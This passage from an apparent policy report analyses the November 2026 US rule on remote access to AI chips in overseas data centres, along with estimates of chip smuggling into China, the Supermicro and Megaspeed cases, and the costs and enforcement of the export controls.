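A Chinese company could also own a data center abroad instead of renting one. The 2023 headquarters test was supposed to require a license for the chips in that case. But the AI Diffusion Rule replaced the earlier license requirements with a worldwide one, which BIS promised in May 2025 not to enforce. A supplier could therefore argue that the headquarters test no longer applied, and that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could buy chips without a license.

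BIS addressed companies of this kind in guidance dated May 31, 2026. In the November rule, the agency says that a license is already required for them and that the control on rentals is "a logical extension of existing controls." But Morrison Foerster describes the rule as restoring the earlier license requirements, which suggests that something had lapsed. The firm also calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centers with Chinese remote users "significant but contestable."

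The dispute matters mainly for past shipments. If there was no gap, companies that supplied such data centers in 2025 and early 2026 may have broken the law. If there was one, BIS can regulate future shipments but would struggle to punish the companies for earlier ones.

### Section 744.24

BIS released its rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. The idea was not new. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, reported in August that officials were considering it. BIS invoked ECRA to skip the usual notice and comment, so the public can comment only after the fact, until January 19, 2027. (Following an executive order, the text has "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence.")

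Under the new section 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips abroad needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The section does not declare that renting out a computer is an export. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without entirely abandoning it.

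Suppose a Japanese company orders 1,000 H200s for a data center in Osaka and has agreed to rent them all to a Chinese AI developer. The new section covers the H200 because the chip falls under 3A090, though high-bandwidth memory sold separately is exempt. The seller needs a license because the developer has its headquarters in China and the order exceeds 12 million TPP, the level above which BIS counts computing power as significant. At 15,824 TPP per chip, the order comes to 15.8 million.

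The table converts the threshold into chips, using the scores the makers' specifications give.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 574 | 71 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |

ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway total 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. BIS wants to deny Chinese companies computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. The limit is strict for training, since 758 H200s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. But they could train a much smaller model in weeks or run a large one.

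BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers," which share resources and balance their work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings. Three linked sites with 300 H200s each for the same Chinese customer would together exceed the threshold, though each is far below it. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve such customers from the rest. A developer could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unconnected companies. That would be a poor way to train one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well enough for inference.

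### Knowledge, and what happens after the sale

The seller's duty depends on what it knows at the time of the sale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate failure to look. A seller that asks careful questions and gets false answers is in a much better position than one that doesn't ask. BIS also expects data centers, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

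Now suppose the Osaka data center has only Japanese customers when the chips arrive, and signs the Chinese developer a year later. The seller has done nothing wrong, but the EAR treat a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item does not move. Whoever makes the change, whether the data center's owner, its operator or another company, needs a license, even if they had no part in the original purchase. In effect, BIS can regulate which customers a foreign data center serves for as long as the chips are in use.

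Foreign companies also cannot rely on the de minimis rule. Under section 744.24, an American chip built into a foreign machine stays covered, whatever its share of the machine's value, if anyone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

Operators that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions." This is a serious threat to data center companies, which will need new chips, but it is an odd way to enforce a license requirement. It may reflect doubt about how far a new rule can apply to chips exported lawfully under the old rules.

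Officials review applications case by case. In January, BIS kept a stricter policy, a presumption of denial, for data centers that Chinese companies own outside China. ByteDance could therefore have a better chance of renting B200s from a foreign company than of installing them in its own data center abroad.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shopping site displays or the videos a social network plays next. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security than advanced AI models. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommending videos. It will also be hard to enforce, because the chips that rank videos can also train language models. As with the old exception for civilian buyers in China, customers are exempt if their purpose is harmless, and the seller has to judge whether that purpose is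 real.

### Five countries and an exemption for Americans

Under the second part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the tenants are. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the National Security Adviser. Singapore's inclusion is a sharp change because it has been on the shorter of BIS's two lists for License Exception STA since 2011.

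Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if they or their suppliers file reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. The exemption does not cover section 744.24. The table shows how the two requirements combine for 1,000 H200s and assumes that ByteDance, where it is the tenant, is training a language model.

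| Data center | Tenant | License because of the tenant | License because of the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Local firms | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | ByteDance | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | Local firms | No | No, with reports |
| American company in Malaysia | ByteDance | Yes | No, with reports |
| British company in Norway | ByteDance | Yes | No |
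| American company in Virginia | ByteDance | No | No |

The American exemption makes some sense as a security measure, because US officials can inspect and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one. It also gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over every local competitor. In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) foresees a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore. The AI Diffusion Rule had favored the same companies, but it gave local ones a quota or a low-volume exception.

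The November rule singles out a few suspect countries, an approach BIS had rejected in the AI Diffusion Rule. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, expects smuggling networks to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. To discourage this, BIS has warned that it may impose import restrictions or new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system.

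The third part of the rule tightens the foundry rule of January 2025, which let a foundry or packaging company clear an unapproved designer's chip by confirming its transistor count. BIS has narrowed this option for designers from places that need a license for advanced chips, including the five new countries. A start-up in Singapore that designs an ordinary processor may therefore face more of the rules BIS devised for Chinese designers.

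### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the National Security Council and the Treasury Department with writing the rule and directing the work. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

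BIS did not explain why it included the statement. It could be a courtesy to the two bodies or a way of disclaiming responsibility for their work. Either way, the statement means that BIS did not decide what was in the rule, even though it has the legal power to issue it and employs the engineers and licensing officers who will have to apply it. The Treasury has no regular role in reviewing dual-use licenses.

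The 2010 planners also wanted cabinet members to oversee export controls, as the board of a single licensing agency with its own staff and statute. In 2026 senior officials took charge without creating such an agency. This fits the H20 and H200 decisions, which the President announced himself, although those loosened the controls and this one tightened them. Companies trying to predict the next rule may learn more from the White House's relations with Beijing than from BIS publications.

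### Halted shipments and cautious governments

Chinese companies had expected restrictions. Four days before BIS released the rule, International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) linked the rush to the bill the House had passed. The companies may have secured some capacity in time, but any large rental abroad needs a license by February unless it qualifies for the recommender exception.

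Suppliers went further than the rule required. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026, *No Red Flags*). Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already ordered. Data center companies with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects. The rule allows all of these exports with a license, so suppliers probably stopped because they were unsure how long licenses would take and feared new accusations. US authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a large Singaporean buyer of Nvidia chips.

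The governments affected avoided a confrontation. Singapore said within hours that it was studying the measure and talking to US officials about "trusted access" for its companies. It also said it did not condone firms using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' laws. Malaysia said its data centers must comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose by defying the country that controls the supply of chips.

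### American data centers and the bills in Congress

Section 744.24 applies to chips exported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover data centers in the United States. The Center for Technology and Statecraft estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from such data centers. ByteDance accounts for most of that, and the center expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Rogelberg points out that some of this computing may have nothing to do with Chinese AI laboratories, since ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent of TikTok's American business.

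Even the low estimate is about 30 times the threshold that now applies abroad. Some of the demand that the rule blocks in Malaysia could move to the United States. That would bring American companies revenue and make the customers easier to monitor, but it would leave Chinese developers with the computing power that BIS set out to deny them.

The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by letting BIS regulate a foreigner's use of a chip even if the chip has not crossed a border. The Senate had not passed it by early December. Nanos and colleagues also list the MATCH Act, the bill on allied chipmaking equipment, as still to come. In late November lawmakers were negotiating over adding it to the annual defense act. Congress had enacted ECRA in 2018 and the computer controls in 1997 through earlier annual defense acts. Commerce Secretary Lutnick is due to testify on December 17 to the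 Senate Banking Committee, where the remote access bill is pending.

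## What the chip controls have achieved and cost

By the end of 2025, the AI chips in China had about as much computing power as two million H100s, and smugglers may have supplied a third of it. Nobody can observe how much computing power China would have had without the controls, so judgments of their effect depend on estimates, some very rough.

### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025. An H100 equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as more than two.

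The group estimated smuggling from both the export side and the Chinese side. For the export side, it collected indictments and press investigations describing nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100 equivalents. It reduced that total to account for false reports and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists detect between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the volume each one handles.

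Two earlier estimates came from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and from Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table gives all the estimates in H100 equivalents.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
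| Epoch AI, from diversion | Through 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | Through 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for its resale estimate. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases.

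Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of the central estimate. Countries often record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, but this gap is large, and Malaysia is only one possible route.

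Some of the chips reached buyers that the United States had specifically barred. In *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, Yang (2026) reported such purchases in November.

### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other men with conspiring to divert servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The case involves $2.5 billion worth of servers, but Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically alleges only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, one defendant pleaded guilty in October, and the third is a fugitive. Supermicro says it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct broke its own rules.

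Prosecutors also announced a smaller case that month against three people who allegedly tried to send chips worth millions of dollars to China through Thailand, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company founded in 2023, rents out computing power. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. The Commerce Department began examining the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In November 2026 the government confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed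 over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over the affair.

On December 8 prosecutors connected the two cases by adding a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Supermicro indictment and alleging that the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say Shao's electronics company has ties to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) calls this the government's most definitive allegation yet against Megaspeed, which is not a defendant and has said its business is lawful. Shao is believed to be in China.

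The indictment does not accuse Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of taking part. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Huang, who has acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably happened several customers down the chain. He also said Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips.

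The new indictment also raises the possibility that smuggling estimates may count some chips twice. In April Epoch AI counted the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases separately, because Megaspeed appeared to have different suppliers from the company that bought Supermicro's servers. In the extreme case, if the Supermicro count included every missing Megaspeed chip, the known total would fall from about 282,000 H100 equivalents to 171,000.

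### Rented chips

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI did not count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates a total of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, including access to Western cloud services. It also estimates that Chinese AI services would need 2.8 million, but acknowledges that this method involved much more guesswork.

Epoch AI's figures imply that about two million of these were physically in China. The other 700,000 or so could be rentals, though differences in method could explain part of the gap. The Center for Technology and Statecraft's figures suggest a similar or larger number of rentals by the end of 2026. American data centers provide 13 percent of China's remote access. If that share includes the 60,000 Blackwells ByteDance is expected to use in the United States, China's remote access totals at least 460,000 Blackwells, or about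 a million H100 equivalents. This estimate is rough, because ByteDance's share alone is uncertain by a factor of 20.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were commercially available to rent. Chinese developers may therefore have obtained about as much computing power by renting as from smugglers, and most of the rentals needed no license before November 2026.

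### Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

China has a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled computing power equals a third of China's stock and 3 percent of the world's, which implies that China has about 9 percent of the total. With ChinaTalk's higher count, which includes rentals, the share is about 12 percent.

The controls also made legal computing power expensive. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, with the combined speed of about 220,000 H100s, or about $82,000 per H100 equivalent. Supermicro's servers cost the buyer under $18,000 per H100 equivalent, and smuggled chips sell in China for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A Chinese company could therefore pay less than half as much for the same computing speed on the black market. This comparison undervalues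 the H20, which is better suited to inference, but it shows why a company training a model might prefer a smuggled Blackwell.

Chinese developers say the chip shortage matters. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its technical report on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek wrote that the model has narrower knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computation. Developers who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but an admission of weakness in a technical report is fairly credible.

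Even so, Chinese models have not fallen far behind. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that they had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. There are several possible reasons why a country with about a tenth of the computing power could stay that close:

- Developers who are behind can copy methods that others have published, and avoid paying for experiments that failed.
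- The controls did little to limit training in their first year, when Chinese companies could still buy the H800.
- Chips stay useful for years. IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips from the H100's generation.
- Smuggling and rentals made up part of the shortfall.

The size of the lag also doesn't show how much of it the controls caused. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rule, so there is almost no chatbot competition from before the controls to compare with. American companies also had more money to spend and bought far more chips, so they would probably have led without the controls.

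In 2026 the Chinese government also began contributing to the shortage. If reports of 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong are correct, Beijing was keeping out nearly as much computing power as smugglers had brought in through 2025, since an H200 calculates as fast as an H100. The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, especially in running many experiments at once and serving large numbers of users, but the evidence is too weak to estimate the delay in months.

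### Chinese processors

In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B processors, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, most of them less powerful versions such as the H20. Epoch AI takes the large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent as a sign that Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips. Huawei was aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910s of two types. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

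Huawei's sales are a poor guide to what Chinese factories can produce, because the company has drawn on a large stock of dies made in Taiwan. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported in March 2025 that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, on orders from companies acting for Huawei. Such orders were one reason for the foundry rule of January 2025.

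Those factories are improving. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's AI dies worked, up from about 20 percent a year earlier. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, and expects 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of that capacity for them. It also has to make phone processors and other chips, but SemiAnalysis thinks a fraction of the capacity would support a large domestic market.

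The Ascend 910C combines two dies and computes a little over three-quarters as fast as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies have had trouble obtaining since the United States restricted exports of it in December 2024. Memory probably limits production more than dies do, and CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is unlikely to ease the shortage much before 2027. The shortage is some evidence that the memory control worked, though the control also gave CXMT a guaranteed market.

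China's drive to make its own chips began before the controls, though critics often argue that the controls caused it. China created a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan, published the following year, aimed to replace many imports. Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in 2018, before BIS put the company on the Entity List.

The controls made Chinese AI companies more interested in domestic chips. The Chinese government could pay for factories, but before the controls these companies had little reason to accept slower processors and unfamiliar software. After October 2022, they had to consider whether their next Nvidia order would be legal. The April 2025 ban on the H20 removed Huawei's strongest legal competitor for a few months, and the Chinese government then limited Nvidia's return. The controls therefore probably sped up China's existing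 effort to build its own chip industry, mainly by giving it customers, as Beijing's import policy later did too.

### Costs to American and allied companies

The clearest figures come from companies' reports to investors. In May 2025 Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and supply commitments it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. AMD estimated that the restrictions on its MI308 would cost it up to about $800 million. Applied Materials, an American chip-equipment maker, expected the Affiliates Rule to reduce its revenue by about $600 million in fiscal 2026, before the government suspended it.

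These are large sums, but demand elsewhere has more than replaced Nvidia's lost sales. In the quarter that ended in October 2026 alone, its data center revenue was six times the value of all the H20s it had sold in China before the ban. Nvidia still has enough money for research, although opponents of the controls warned that lost sales would leave too little. A company whose products are in less demand could not replace lost sales as easily.

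In a 2024 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value after their Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' profits, bank borrowing and employment also fell. The study covers earlier controls on particular companies as well as the chip controls, and the fall in market value reflects investors' expectations rather than the suppliers' eventual losses.

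Licensing delays also hurt exporters, even on sales that the government eventually approves. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed 31 exporters, mostly large chip companies, in early 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and 54 percent had lost business because of delays. Most said allied governments decide within 60 days. Companies that named China as a main market reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others.

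The sample is small, and trade associations distributed the survey, so companies with complaints were probably more likely to reply. A survey by the US-China Business Council, an industry group with similar interests, had similar results. *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) found that some applications had been pending for one to two years. Most companies said that comparable applications used to take one to three months.

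The harm to allies is harder to see because their sales to China initially grew. ASML's revenue from China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €10.2 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports, as Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they could still import. Part of that was probably stockpiling, which would reduce later orders. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have lost some control over their factories in China. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2025 ended arrangements that had let these factories receive American equipment without individual licenses, and it now limits their capacity and level of technology.

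### Why official figures show shorter delays

BIS reported an average processing time of 62 days in 2025, about a third of the wait that most companies in the CSIS survey described. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the official average covers all kinds of goods and only applications that BIS has finished processing. An application held for a year does not affect the average until officials decide it.

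In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the 62 days with 38 in 2023 and blamed the department's current leaders. But the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, under the previous administration. The number of applications BIS processed did fall in 2025, to about 30,500, a fifth below the average for 2019 to 2023. Warren also cited reports that Kessler was stalling applications to review them himself. Several exporters in the CSIS survey said that applications for China seemed to be waiting at the last stage for guidance from BIS leaders, a delay that more licensing officers would not fix.

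Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20 percent at BIS.

### Staff, checks and penalties

A GAO review in June 2025 found that BIS's budget had roughly doubled since fiscal year 2013, or grown by about half after inflation, and that its funded positions had risen from 403 to 585. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks and other technology from foreign suppliers. The enforcement side grew from 171 positions to 247. The side that reviews licenses and writes the rules had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

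Its work grew much faster, as the table of GAO's figures shows.

| | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Reviews of which department controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |

The last row probably reflects the clearer line the Obama-era reform drew between the two control lists. The reform was less successful at getting agencies to share information. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system and sends them to the other departments through USXPORTS, which is classified. Some of its reports on foreign buyers are in a third system that few people outside BIS can open. Officials in other departments told GAO that they sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the appeal process, which would let them see the full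 file. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed.

End-use checks are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that goods are where they should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025. Only 54 took place before the goods shipped, about one for every 560 applications the bureau processed that year. Checks after shipment can expose a diversion and help convict those responsible, but by then the chips may be in China.

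Penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The total depends on a few large cases. The design software company Cadence paid $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, but BIS's enforcement figures cover much more than chips, and the year's convictions include people who smuggled guns to Mexico and a man who exported stolen vehicles.

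BIS has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, and would add 40 export control officers abroad, according to Mondaq. The request would also add 290 enforcement agents and 38 engineers, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some of the money would pay for work on import tariffs, which BIS now investigates in addition to its work on export controls.

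### Are fewer items easier to police?

Gates argued in 2010 that officials with fewer items to watch would catch more of the dangerous exports. BIS could not test this on its whole workload because the reform moved thousands of military items onto BIS's list, and Congress and two administrations added new controls. Applications per licensing position rose from about 114 to 174. End-use checks only kept pace with applications, at about four per 100 in both 2013 and 2023. They reached six per 100 in 2025, partly because BIS processed fewer applications.

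The chip controls come closer to testing whether a short control list is enough to prevent large-scale smuggling, and the evidence suggests it is not. The controls cover a small number of expensive products from a few designers, which should be easier to track than the latches and lug nuts Gates complained about. Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is 290,000 H100 equivalents smuggled. Smugglers had strong incentives and could move chips through any country with a data center industry. Officials had thousands of possible buyers to check, even though they had few products to recognize.

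A short list seems to help investigators once they know where to look. Most of the computing power in the known smuggling cases is tied to just two companies, so a few successful investigations could make a large difference. But investigations take time. The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and prosecutors did not file charges connected to it until December 2026.
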